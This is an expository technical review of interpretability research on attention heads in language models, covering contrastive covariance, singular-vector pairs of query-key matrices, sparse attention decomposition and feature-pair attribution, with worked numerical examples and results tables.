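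Sen Sharma and colleagues added the queries for two categories, such as fruit and vehicle, and patched in the sum. In 65% of examples, the model then chose the one item that belonged to either category. This is partly expected, because each key's score with the sum is the sum of its scores with the two queries. But some geometries would prevent it. In the imaginary head, the fruit and animal queries were (3, 1) and (3, −1), which add up to (6, 0). The category parts cancel, so the sum cannot distinguish an apple from any other noun with the same first coordinate. On the circle, two queries 90° apart add up to a query for the category halfway between them, so an item from that category would outscore items from both intended categories. The result therefore suggests that the category parts are not usually opposite and probably occupy more than two dimensions. The evidence is weak, though,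 because the test patches dozens of heads together, and each might arrange the categories differently.

The predicates do not seem to need all of a head's dimensions either. In another experiment, the researchers split each query-key matrix into its singular-vector pairs, ignoring position encoding, and trained switches for individual pairs. Patching only the selected pairs in the filter heads scored 0.766 on objects and 0.752 on professions, without the averaging that had improved the main results. But they trained the switches on all the object categories together, so the experiment measures what the categories need as a group and does not separate the direction for fruit from the direction for animals.

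The range of questions also makes a fixed set of perpendicular directions unlikely. In individual examples, the same 79 heads attended to the odd one out, to items that did not fit a category, and to false sentences in a short biography. A head with 128 dimensions can have at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, too few for every such question. More likely, each predicate is a different direction in a shared space of meanings, and related categories have similar queries.

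Measuring those similarities requires splitting the query into parts before comparing or patching it. Lee and colleagues did this for filter heads in two smaller models. Changing the keys only within the span of five category directions moved much, but not all, of the attention to another item.

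## Isolating the directions for one feature by contrasting matched and unmatched pairs

Moving a whole query between prompts shows that it contains the category, but not which of its directions encode it. Lee and colleagues look for those directions by comparing two groups of query-key pairs from the same head. The key has the property that the query specifies in one group but not in the other. Whatever the groups have in common should cancel when we subtract one average from the other. The method needs no training, unlike sparse autoencoders or the switches that Sen Sharma and colleagues used.

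### The calculation

The outer product q kᵀ is a square table with a row for each coordinate of the query and a column for each coordinate of the key. Each cell holds the product of the two coordinates. The diagonal adds up to the ordinary dot product q·k, so the table contains the score along with a record of which query coordinates occurred with which key coordinates. The method has five steps:

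1. Choose a feature and collect queries and keys from one head. Call a pair matched if the key has the value of the feature that the query asks for, and unmatched if it has another value. Keep everything else as similar as possible between the two groups.
2. Average q kᵀ over the matched pairs to get C⁺, and over the unmatched pairs to get C⁻.
3. Subtract to get the contrastive covariance, ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
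4. Take the singular value decomposition of ΔC and count how many singular values it takes to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. This count, r, is the estimated rank of the feature.
5. Keep the first r singular vectors on each side. They are a basis for the feature in the queries and another in the keys.

Despite the name, the method does not subtract the mean from the queries or the keys first. Suppose that every query contains the same vector m. Its contribution to ΔC is

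m (k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ

where k̄⁺ is the mean matched key and k̄⁻ the mean unmatched key. This is zero only if the two means are equal. A vector that all the keys share does cancel, provided that the same queries appear in both groups.

In *PRISM-Δ*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same algebra to make a model attend more to marked passages. They contrast a model's keys when the question is relevant to the context with its keys when the question is irrelevant, and then amplify the directions that differ. They prove that a direction is removed if its products are the same under both conditions, which is a stricter requirement than being present in both. On a test of whether Qwen3-4B follows a marked statement that contradicts its training, their method raised the score from 45.0% to 99.1%. An earlier method that decomposes the two conditions separately reached 99.0%, so the result is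 little evidence of whether the subtraction helps.

### A task with known answers

Lee and colleagues first tried their method on a small attention model whose features they had designed. Each input is a set of vectors, each the sum of a class label, two hidden variables z₁ and z₂, and noise. A final vector contains the z₁ and z₂ of one of the others, and the model has to find the matching vector and output its label, one of ten. The heads were 8 or 16 dimensions wide and reached 99% accuracy, except that the 8-dimensional head reached only about 85% in a version with continuous variables.

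In the simpler version, z₁ is a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. With three numbers it has eight possible values, the corners of a cube. In a matched pair, the query and the key have the same corner. In an unmatched pair, the key has one of the other seven, whose average is −z₁/7 because all eight corners add up to zero. Averaging over z₁ gives

E[z₁ z₁ᵀ] − E[z₁ (−z₁/7)ᵀ] = I + I/7 = (8/7) I

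where I is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3. The terms that involve z₂ cancel because both groups treat z₂ in the same way. ΔC therefore has rank 3 too, unless the head's weights squash z₁ into fewer dimensions.

The estimated ranks matched the true ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both variables. In one 16-dimensional head, the researchers projected the queries and keys onto the directions for a three-number z₁ and recovered the cube, with queries and keys that had the same z₁ value at the same corner.

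They then tested the directions by swapping parts of two keys. If P is the projection onto a feature's key directions, the swap is

k_a → k_a + P(k_b − k_a)

k_b → k_b + P(k_a − k_b)

Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention from the correct vector to the other one. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had much less effect, except when the subspaces were nearly as large as the head, because the swap then exchanges almost the whole key.

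The method failed when the two variables needed more dimensions than the head had. The head represented z₁ and z₂ in superposition, using overlapping directions, and the estimated ranks no longer matched the true ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this possible because it gives most of the weight to the highest score, so some interference among the other scores has little effect. They leave open how often such superposition occurs in real models.

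### Why each category has rank 1

For language models, Lee and colleagues used Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and most of the detailed results are for Llama. They wrote 2,000 list prompts like those of Sen Sharma and colleagues, with at least five items from each category, and kept the three heads that gave the requested items the most attention relative to the other items. For each category, they paired the query at the last token with keys of items inside and outside the category. The contrasts for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries all had rank 1.

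This sounds like evidence that the head has a single direction for fruit, but the calculation would give rank 1 for almost any arrangement of the keys. Every query in the fruit contrast asks for fruit. If the remaining variation in the queries is unrelated to the variation in the keys, the average of the products is the product of the averages:

C⁺ = q̄_f k̄_fᵀ, C⁻ = q̄_f k̄_nᵀ

ΔC = q̄_f (k̄_f − k̄_n)ᵀ

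Here q̄_f is the mean query for fruit, k̄_f is the mean key of a fruit, and k̄_n is the mean key of the other items. A column times a row always has rank 1, so the result would have rank 1 even if the fruit keys were spread over ten dimensions.

In practice a query and a key from the same prompt are not quite independent, because the query may reflect which fruits were in the list. Any such relationship adds another matrix to ΔC, which could raise its rank, but the estimate can easily miss this at the 99% threshold. In a made-up example, the mean fruit query has length 10 and k̄_f and k̄_n are 4 apart, so the first singular value is 40. A second one of 3 would contribute 9 out of 1,609 to the sum of squares, or 0.6%, and the estimated rank would stay at 1. If subtracting the mean query over all categories left a fruit-specific part of length 2, the first singular value would fall to 8. The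 second would still be 3 but would now contribute 12%, so the estimated rank would be 2. *TriAttention* found that mean queries can be this dominant in Qwen3-8B.

The imaginary fruit-and-animal head, with queries (3, 1) and (3, −1) and noun keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), shows where the shared component ends up. Leaving out the comma, the two contrasts are

fruit: ΔC = (3, 1)ᵀ (0, 2)

animal: ΔC = (3, −1)ᵀ (0, −2)

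The subtraction has removed the noun axis from the keys and left the axis that separates fruit from animals. The query directions are just the original queries, so most of the "fruit direction" for queries is the component that the animal query also has.

The angles between the category directions would be more informative than the ranks, but Lee and colleagues do not report them in the main text or the appendices. The angles would also need a baseline. On the query side, a long shared component makes all the cosines high. On the key side, the subtraction tends to make them negative. If the lists contain only five categories, all equally common and equally distinct, any two key directions have a cosine of −1/4. The five directions also sum to zero, so they span four dimensions instead of five. A cosine of −1/4 between fruit and animals would then just match the baseline, whereas 0.5 would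 suggest that the head treats them as related.

The researchers projected queries and keys onto the five category directions for each side and plotted the main axes of variation. In the plots, the first axis separated all queries from all keys, which fits the opposed clusters that Wertheimer and colleagues measured. The categories spread out along the second and third axes, and the queries had the same layout as the keys, with fruit queries lined up with fruit keys. Some alignment was likely because the researchers had chosen heads that attend to the right items, but the rank-1 calculation does not guarantee a matching layout.

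A second plot showed only the keys for 13 categories. Countries, states and cities formed one group, animals and birds another, and foods, fruits and liquids a third. This grouping fits a shared space of meanings better than a set of unrelated directions.

The swaps are stronger evidence because they change what the head does. In 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped the category parts of two keys, one from the requested category and one from another. This moved far more attention than a swap in a random five-dimensional subspace. The swap also used only the key directions, so the shared component on the query side could not have affected the choice of subspace.

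Some attention did not move, which the researchers take as a sign that their method missed some features. If the lists contain only the five categories, the mean keys of any two categories differ only inside the swapped subspace. The attention that stayed would then depend mostly on how individual items differ from others in their category, such as in their exact meaning or their place in the list.

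### Order and identity in entity binding

The same method gives more informative ranks when the query varies within the contrast. Lee and colleagues used it to study binding, which is how a model tracks which things in a text belong together. A typical prompt describes nine lettered boxes with one object in each and ends with a question about which box the jam is in.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had found that language models combine three ways of answering such questions. One uses order, so if the jam was in the second pair, the model retrieves the second box. Another is lexical, where the model retrieves the box associated with the word "jam". The third is a direct pointer to the answer, which models need when the answer appears earlier in the text than the word used in the question. With 20 groups of entities, order dominated in Gemma-2-2B at the beginning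 and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of its other answers there came from positions close to the one that order indicated.

For their own experiment, Lee and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts and found nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They set up two contrasts:

- For order, they used the same nine objects in every prompt and always asked about the same one, but shuffled the list. They contrasted the box in the matching position with the other boxes.
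- For lexical identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the object in question, for example changing "jam" to "pen" throughout. They contrasted the key of the jam's box with the key of the pen's box, which has the same position and the same letter.

The order contrast usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical contrast usually had rank 9 or 10.

The order result does not follow from the design in the way that the category result does. Write q̄_g for the mean query when the jam is in the g-th pair, and q̄ for the average of these nine. Let d_g be the mean key of the jam's box minus the mean key of the other boxes in the same prompts, and d̄ the average of the nine d_g. If queries and keys otherwise vary independently, then

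ΔC = (1/9) Σ_g (q̄_g − q̄) d_gᵀ + q̄ d̄ᵀ

The first term contains the order information, and its rank could be anything up to eight. Fitting nine positions into two or three dimensions is therefore a real property of these heads. It would also help explain the near misses that Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw, because neighbouring positions would probably have similar keys.

The second term comes from the shared component of the query and would vanish if the jam's box had the same mean key as the others. But the matching box is always the jam's own box, and its key probably reflects the word "jam", since lexical retrieval depends on that. So one of the two or three directions could represent the word instead of its position. This should matter less for the swaps, because the objects queried in the test prompts were not used to compute the order contrast.

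Pooling the five categories into a single contrast would fix the problem with their ranks. Each category would be the matched one in turn, so if the categories were equally common, d̄ would be zero and the mean query would drop out. The rank could then be any value up to four, and it would equal the number of dimensions the categories use together.

For the lexical contrast, the estimated rank cannot exceed the number of different objects that the prompts ask about. The estimate levelled off at 9 or 10 as the researchers added more objects to the calculation, which suggests that it doesn't simply reflect the nine objects in each prompt. These heads seem to fit many words into a common space of about ten dimensions.

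In 1,000 new prompts, the researchers swapped parts of the keys between the correct box and another box chosen at random. Swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect. A fixed preference for certain positions is unlikely to explain the shift, because the positions were chosen at random and such a preference would hinder the shift about as often as it helped.

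These swaps did not change the queries, so they do not test the query directions. Oh and Demberg (2026) tested both queries and keys in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, using a harder task where the prompt exchanges the contents of two boxes before asking about one of them. They computed the mean query and the mean key for each of the original box-object pairs. Adding the difference between two pairs' means to a query or key shifts it from one pair to the other. The table gives the change in the log attention ratio, where positive numbers indicate a move towards the other pair.

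| What they shifted | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Query and keys together | −0.12 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |

In Gemma, shifting the query multiplied the attention ratio by about 14. Shifting the keys had a similar effect, and shifting both cancelled the effect, as expected if the head compares queries with keys. In Llama, shifting the query had no more effect than shifting it in a random direction, and adding the query shift to the key shift cancelled little of the key shift's effect.

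Oh and Demberg point out that differences between means can miss information that a model stores nonlinearly or across several subspaces. They also studied different heads and a different task from Lee and colleagues, so their Llama result does not contradict the aligned order and lexical clusters that Lee and colleagues plotted in the same model. But it shows that a convincing effect on the key side does not guarantee that the corresponding query direction matters.

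### Dividing one score among features

Once the query directions for order and lexical identity are known, they can be used to split an individual score. With P_order and P_lex as the projections onto those directions, the parts of the query are

q_order = P_order q

q_lex = P_lex (q − q_order)

q_rest = q − q_order − q_lex

The dot product of each part with a key gives that part's contribution to the score. If the two subspaces overlap, the result depends on which projection comes first. Lee and colleagues project onto the order subspace first because it has fewer dimensions. Any overlap is therefore counted as order.

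In their worked example, the lexical part contributed more to the score than the order part, though they note that this may only reflect the lexical part's higher rank. The two parts together did not account for the whole score. Each part also contributed some score to a different wrong box. The attention weights alone could easily have hidden these errors, because the softmax shrinks all but the highest scores.

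The size of each contribution may be misleading because the query still includes its mean, part of which may lie along the order directions. The unexplained part can also include a term that is the same for all keys and therefore cancels in the softmax. The swaps are better evidence of what the head uses.

### Features that researchers have to name first

A researcher must already know which feature to look for in order to form matched and unmatched pairs. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect the search to be hard to automate. Features differ in rank, and if two components both make a head attend to the same token, the head's attention pattern will not show how the components differ.

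*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits the model's weights into components. In one attention layer, it found interpretable components behind several behaviours, such as attending to the previous token. Most of the attention components spanned several heads, so directions that researchers find in a single head may be only parts of larger components.

A contrast can also return a unit that the model does not use. When the toy head had enough room, it matched each coordinate of z₁ independently, as a separate feature. The contrast correctly found the space these coordinates occupied, but it was the researchers who had grouped them as "z₁". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a similar case in a model trained on the board game Othello. Earlier work had found linear directions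 for the state of the board, and the new study recovered them from one set of vectors for the squares, another for the colours and a matrix that combines the two. A fruit direction could likewise combine more basic properties, such as being edible and growing on a plant, and the category contrast would still have rank 1.

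## The case for a few direction pairs fixed by the head's weights

The singular-vector pairs of a head's query-key matrix are candidate directions that can be found without first naming a feature. Each pair adds σ (x·u)(y·v) to the score, and the pairs are the same for every input. (Q-Filters instead decomposed a set of collected queries, which depends on the sample texts.) On this account, inputs differ in which pairs contribute to the score, and only a few pairs contribute much at a time.

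Two inputs can use the same pair even when their queries point in opposite directions along it, because (x·u)(y·v) is positive whenever both factors have the same sign. In the imaginary fruit-and-animal head, the fruit query matched apple on the second axis because both numbers were positive, and the animal query matched dog because both were negative.

### From channels between heads to attention scores

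The idea came from work on how heads pass information to one another. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". A name-mover head in layer 9 copies a name into the answer, and inhibition heads in earlier layers reduce that head's attention to the repeated name, "John".

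Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each inhibition head writes into the directions that the name mover reads. Comparing whole weight matrices gave mostly noise, but when they split the inhibition heads' output weights into singular components, one component usually stood out from the other 63. Removing that component generally weakened the name mover's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%. Scaling it one way made the name mover avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, so a single direction encoded both signals. This is only indirect evidence about query-key matrices, because the components came from the heads' output weights. Merullo and colleagues also found no such channel for keys.

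In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) decomposed the query-key matrix itself into direction pairs. Many pairs were interpretable, for example linking two parts of an object or an object with its background. In early layers, the u and v of a pair tended to be similar, so image patches attended to patches like themselves. This similarity generally fell in deeper layers, although in some models it rose again near the last layer.

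Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, counted how many pairs a head needs for a particular decision, which neither of the studies above did. They split GPT-2 small's attention scores into contributions from each pair, in cases where a head gave one token more than half its attention. They then discarded the largest set of contributions that added up to zero or less, which typically left 20 or fewer of the 64 pairs, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mainly used one pair, and an inhibition head used about six. A head that looks for duplicate tokens used a broad range, which is reasonable because any property of a token can help identify a copy. Scores on unrelated text were also sparse.

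### Why training might align singular vectors with features

There is no obvious reason for singular vectors to match anything the model represents. To find out when they would, Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the toy network whose 20 features had settled into ten opposite pairs. Each token is a sum of randomly chosen features with random strengths. The network learns to reconstruct those strengths from the token, and the head learns to match a target attention pattern. The researchers set the target by choosing how much each combination of a query-side feature and a key-side feature should add to the score.

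In the simplest case only one combination counts, a feature f in the reading token with a feature g in the earlier token. After training, the query-key matrix M had one large singular value, with f along its u and g along its v. The intuition is as follows:

1. The score that f and g produce together is fᵀMg. It has to be large, while the scores of other features with g have to be small, so Mg must point roughly along f.
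2. By the same argument, Mᵀf must point roughly along g.
3. Applying both steps gives MᵀMg ≈ c g for some constant c, which is the defining property of a right singular vector.

The main theorem gives the exact form. Let F be the sum of f_i f_iᵀ over all query-side features, which records how they overlap, and let G be the same for the key side. The trained matrix is then

M = α (F⁻¹f)(G⁻¹g)ᵀ

It has rank 1, and its singular vectors are the two features corrected for their covariance with the others. For example, suppose the query side has only two features, f = (1, 0) and a second one at (0.6, 0.8). Then F⁻¹f = (1, −0.75), which has a dot product of 1 with f and 0 with the other feature. The head can therefore detect f without responding to the other feature, but the singular vector's cosine with f is 0.8. The head reads the feature along the singular vector, while the model writes it along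 f. Multiplying the singular vector by F recovers f. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, F is a multiple of the identity matrix and the two directions are the same.

The theorem applies to a head trained to imitate a second head whose matrix already has this form, including the correction for covariance. It shows that no other matrix reproduces the second head's attention on random tokens. The second head's matrix is a sensible target because it is the least-squares solution for a matrix that responds only to the combination of f with g, but the theorem does not show that learning to predict text would give a real head a target like this.

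Aligning several feature pairs is harder because singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so the features can align with them only if they are nearly perpendicular too. In the toy network, training moved the features into this arrangement. With one pair of interest, f and g became perpendicular to all the other features, which shifted into the remaining dimensions. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction objective, which penalises interference. They prove a version of this claim for a head with fixed weights and one pair already aligned. A second key-side feature will then become perpendicular to the first, provided that this doesn't reduce attention accuracy.

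In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 pairs that mattered to the head aligned with singular vectors, and the pairs with the highest targets had the largest singular values. In a run with four pairs, the first singular vector aligned with its feature after about 1,500 training steps. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, when its feature abruptly became perpendicular to the first.

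The toy network had only one head. In a real model, hundreds of heads read from the same residual stream, and each may need a different set of features to be perpendicular, so the model has less freedom to rearrange its features in this way.

### Uneven, tied and crowded features

Franco and colleagues found that features in GPT-2 are far from evenly spread, using sparse-autoencoder directions as stand-ins for features. On their scale, 0 means a perfectly even spread, and 10 means the most crowded direction holds about 11 times the share it would have if the spread were even. GPT-2's layers ranged from 10 to 55. The theorem that guarantees approximate alignment requires a value below 0.5, so it doesn't apply to GPT-2.

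They therefore ran a simulation in which they froze the toy features, stretched them along one random direction and trained only the head. Even near the top of GPT-2's range, the mean cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector was above 0.75. That is weaker evidence of a match than it would be in a larger space, because a random direction in the ten-dimensional toy space already has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular axes. Correcting for the covariance improved the match considerably.

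Tied singular values are another problem. If two pairs have the same singular value, rotating both u's and both v's by the same angle within their planes gives exactly the same matrix, so the decomposition determines the two planes but not the directions in them. The toy experiments with several pairs avoided this by giving each pair a different target, such as 24, 21, 18 and 15. A head that selects fruits, animals and vehicles equally often may well have near-ties, and then each singular vector could mix categories even if the head represents every category cleanly.

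A head may also need more feature pairs than it has dimensions. Franco and colleagues tested this with heads of 5 and 10 dimensions and up to twice as many pairs. The pairs with the highest targets still each had their own singular vector. The rest all shared the one with the smallest singular value, so the head could not distinguish them and could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another. Filter heads in Llama-70B handle questions about objects, professions and false sentences, so real heads may often have more feature pairs than dimensions.

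The weight components in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoid the limit. There can be more of them than the rank of the matrix, and the method selects them by their effect on the model's output. In a small four-layer language model, the method found a query component for certain uses of verbs such as "is" that interacted with two different key components. Singular vectors cannot show this directly, because each u is paired with exactly one v.

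### Splitting a preference into contributions

Nobody can list the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues indirectly tested whether features align with singular vectors. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features align with singular vectors, then a few singular pairs should account for its attention to that token. They call this sparse attention decomposition.

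The quantity to decompose is the head's preference for one key over the others, since only differences between scores affect attention. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, define relative attention as a key's score minus the average score of the other keys:

relative attention on key j = s_j − average of s_i over all i ≠ j

This is linear in the scores, so each singular pair contributes a definite amount. Suppose that a head has six pairs, in order of decreasing singular value, and attends to "Mary":

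| Pair | Contribution to Mary's score | Average contribution to the other keys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Total | 13.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

Pair 1 provides most of the score but almost none of the preference. Pairs 4 and 6 together contribute 4.4, enough to reach the total of 4.0, so the smallest set that rebuilds the relative attention has two pairs.

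How much each direction pair contributes to relative attention depends on the other keys present. In the fruit-and-animal head, the relative attention of the fruit query on apple is 4.5 when the other keys are dog and the comma. The noun axis contributes 3 of this and the fruit axis contributes 1.5. Without the comma, the noun axis contributes nothing and the fruit axis contributes 2. Any list of the pairs that a head "uses" is therefore relative to a particular context.

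### What GPT-2 and Pythia show

Franco and colleagues used Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints, for the test during training. They gave it one name-completion prompt, about Simon and Andrew, and examined 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. By the end of training, one to four of the 64 singular vectors were typically enough to rebuild the relative attention. In GPT-2, the number was also small in most heads across 128 prompts with different names and wordings.

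These counts are weaker evidence of sparsity than they seem. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, which can produce a low count even when the contributions aren't sparse. For example, if 64 contributions are random noise and happen to have a positive total, that total is usually small compared with the sum of the positive terms, so the three or four largest terms often add up to at least that much.

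The researchers also used a measure that avoids this problem:

S = (average of |c|)² / (average of c²)

where the c's are the contributions. S is 1 if they all have the same size and 1/64 if only one of 64 is non-zero. (In the table above it is 0.43, where the minimum is 1/6.) In Pythia, S fell during training, much as it did in the toy model. Some heads remained less sparse than others, perhaps because they combine more features.

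The fall disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values, so a few large singular values cannot explain the sparsity. But this rotation also changes the matrix, which then no longer gives the head's actual scores. A stricter control would rotate the coordinates of the queries and keys together, which changes the individual contributions but leaves every score the same. That would show whether the singular vectors describe this head more sparsely than other directions do.

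The largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values, which further suggests that the sparsity does not come from a few dominant pairs. In the toy model, by contrast, the most important features got the largest singular values. One likely reason for the difference is that a contribution also depends on how much of u and v the two tokens contain, and real features vary greatly in size. Another is that a strong pair may add about the same amount to every key, like pair 1 in the table. Either way, discarding a head's small singular values could remove the directions that determine where it attends.

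We would expect a sparse decomposition if features align with singular vectors, but finding one doesn't prove that they do. A singular vector could combine several features that always occur together in name-completion prompts, and the decomposition would look just as sparse. Franco and colleagues also acknowledge that some singular vectors may align with directions common to many features.

### Tracing what the head responds to

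Stronger evidence comes from changing the inputs along these directions. In their 2024 study, Franco and Crovella isolated the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the singular vectors a later head was using. Subtracting this part usually made GPT-2 worse at choosing the right name, and adding more of it made the model better. The changes were tiny, and the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after was generally above 0.999. As a control, they made the same changes along randomly chosen singular vectors that the later head was not using.

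Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this into a method for tracing circuits, the chains of components behind a particular answer, from a single run of the model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They project each earlier component's output onto each of the head's singular vectors to get a list of candidate signals, then remove the most influential signals one by one until the attention weight drops below a threshold. They count the removed signals as causes. They applied the method to name completion, choosing a number greater than a given one, and choosing a pronoun, and found that most of the signals used only one singular vector.

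The same head, the name mover in GPT-2, received different signals from different kinds of prompt. When the correct name came second, the head relied on a signal that an automatic procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name came first, the labels described more general cues about repeated structure. The combined query-side signals for the two cases had a negative cosine. This fits Merullo and colleagues' earlier finding that one line carries opposite signals about the two name positions, so the signals from the two kinds of prompt may partly lie along the same singular vector, with opposite signs.

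In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components. But when Franco, Rohr and colleagues grouped the circuits by their signals, the prompts separated first by the order of the names and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. A head can evidently do the same job in two languages with partly different directions.

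Some directions seem to be widely shared. Franco and Crovella found what they call control signals, which produce the attention to sink tokens, and some of the singular vectors involved are nearly identical across heads. A fixed list of pairs can therefore include one that almost every input uses and others that only certain inputs use.

The evidence that each signal has a meaning is weaker. Franco, Rohr and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. On name-completion prompts, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The decline could mean that singular vectors match features less well in larger models, or that larger models' features are harder to describe.

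### Spectra as a guide to head type

If singular pairs are the units a head works with, the singular values alone might indicate what kind of head it is. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, use them to separate retrieval heads, which look up relevant content far back in the text, from streaming heads, which mostly attend to the sink and to recent tokens. Their measure is the effective rank. Divide each singular value by their sum to get proportions p₁, p₂, …, and compute

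effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four singular values have an effective rank of 4 if they are equal, and about 2.6 if their proportions are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues report that heads with a low effective rank tend to attend further back. In Llama-3.1-8B, restricting these heads to the first 128 and the last 256 tokens quickly destroyed the model's ability to find a password in a text of 32,000 tokens. Restricting heads with a high effective rank had little effect.

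They then let only half the heads attend to the whole text and compared ways of choosing that half. These are the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench:

| Heads that attend to the whole text | Score |
|---|---|
| All heads | 48.65 |
| Half, by low effective rank | 47.55 |
| Half, by overall size of the singular values | 40.05 |
| Half, by largest singular value | 39.59 |
| Half, by stable rank | 32.46 |
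| Half, at random | 30.89 |
| Half, by high effective rank | 23.31 |

The ranking clearly contains information about what heads do, and it can be computed without any text. The loss was also small in Qwen3-8B (39.10 to 38.78) but larger in Qwen2.5-7B (37.94 to 34.95). The larger loss may be partly because the calculation leaves out the constant vectors that Qwen2.5 adds to its queries and keys.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to retrieval heads relying on a few dominant matching directions. The poor score for stable rank makes this doubtful. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, also measures concentration but depends mostly on the strongest pairs. A head with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1 has a stable rank of 1.6 and an effective rank of about 53. A head with only two singular values, 10 and 8, has about the same stable rank but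 an effective rank of 2. The absence of many weak pairs may therefore identify retrieval heads better than the presence of a dominant one.

A label computed from a head's weights is also the same for every input, so it can be right only if the head keeps the same role across inputs. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) gives evidence that heads do this in two Qwen3 models, where each head's retrieval score hardly changed between documents. But *PeekKV* (2026) reports that retrieval heads matter most on tasks that depend on recall, and that other heads also play leading roles on some other workloads. It cites evidence that the activity of retrieval heads fluctuates while a model generates text.

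## The case for many interacting pairs of features

Singular vectors come from the weights alone, so a researcher still has to work out what each one responds to. Kamath and colleagues start with features that already have descriptions, and calculate how much each query-key feature pair contributes to the attention score. In their account, many pairs contribute to a typical score, and a head can't be described by a single direction or by one direction per category.

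### Multiplying out the score

Let M be the query-key matrix W_Qᵀ W_K. A sparse autoencoder describes the residual streams of the reading token, x, and the earlier token, y, as

x = Σ a_i f_i + b + e

y = Σ a′_j f_j + b + e′

The f's are feature directions and the a's say how active each feature is, which for most features is zero. The bias b is the same for every token, and e and e′ are whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting these into the score, before scaling, gives

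xᵀMy = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a′_j (f_iᵀMf_j)

+ Σ_i a_i (f_iᵀMb) + Σ_j a′_j (bᵀMf_j) + bᵀMb

+ eᵀMy + (x − e)ᵀMe′

The first line has one term for each pair of active features, the second has the bias terms, and the third has the errors. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution and list the terms by size. With rotary position encoding, M becomes W_Qᵀ R(δ) W_K, so each coefficient also depends on the distance between the tokens. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already split attention scores into feature pairs in a model trained on the board game Othello. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats the scaled f_iᵀMf_j as a property of the weights that measures how strongly two features would attract attention if both were active.

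If b were the mean of the residual stream, the bias terms would be the terms that contain the mean query or the mean key. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) meets this condition by subtracting the mean activation at each position before training a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. This leaves only the item-specific part of the score to divide among feature pairs. At two positions in an example text, one pair was much stronger than all the others. This is only one example, but it shows that a large shared component and a list of feature pairs can describe the same score. In an ordinary autoencoder, b doesn't have to be the mean, and features active on almost every token can contain some of the shared component.

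A head can have many interacting pairs of features and still use few directions. An autoencoder with 24,576 features, a common size for GPT-2 small, gives about 604 million coefficients per head, but the matrix of these coefficients has a rank of at most 64, the width of the head.

### Two matches in one score

In the prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches the second "Aunt Mary" and has to predict "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two strong interactions in the heads that attend back to "Sue", and only weak ones between the two:

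| Query feature | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | weak | strong |

If the match used a single pair of directions, each entry would be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The product of the two strong entries would then equal the product of the two weak entries, which is impossible, so the table has rank at least 2. The general bias towards names in these heads is in addition to this.

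The researchers tested the second kind of match with a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key of "Sally" in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, without changing the information those heads copy. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, so that later heads could not compensate, they could get the same result by editing fewer than half as many heads.

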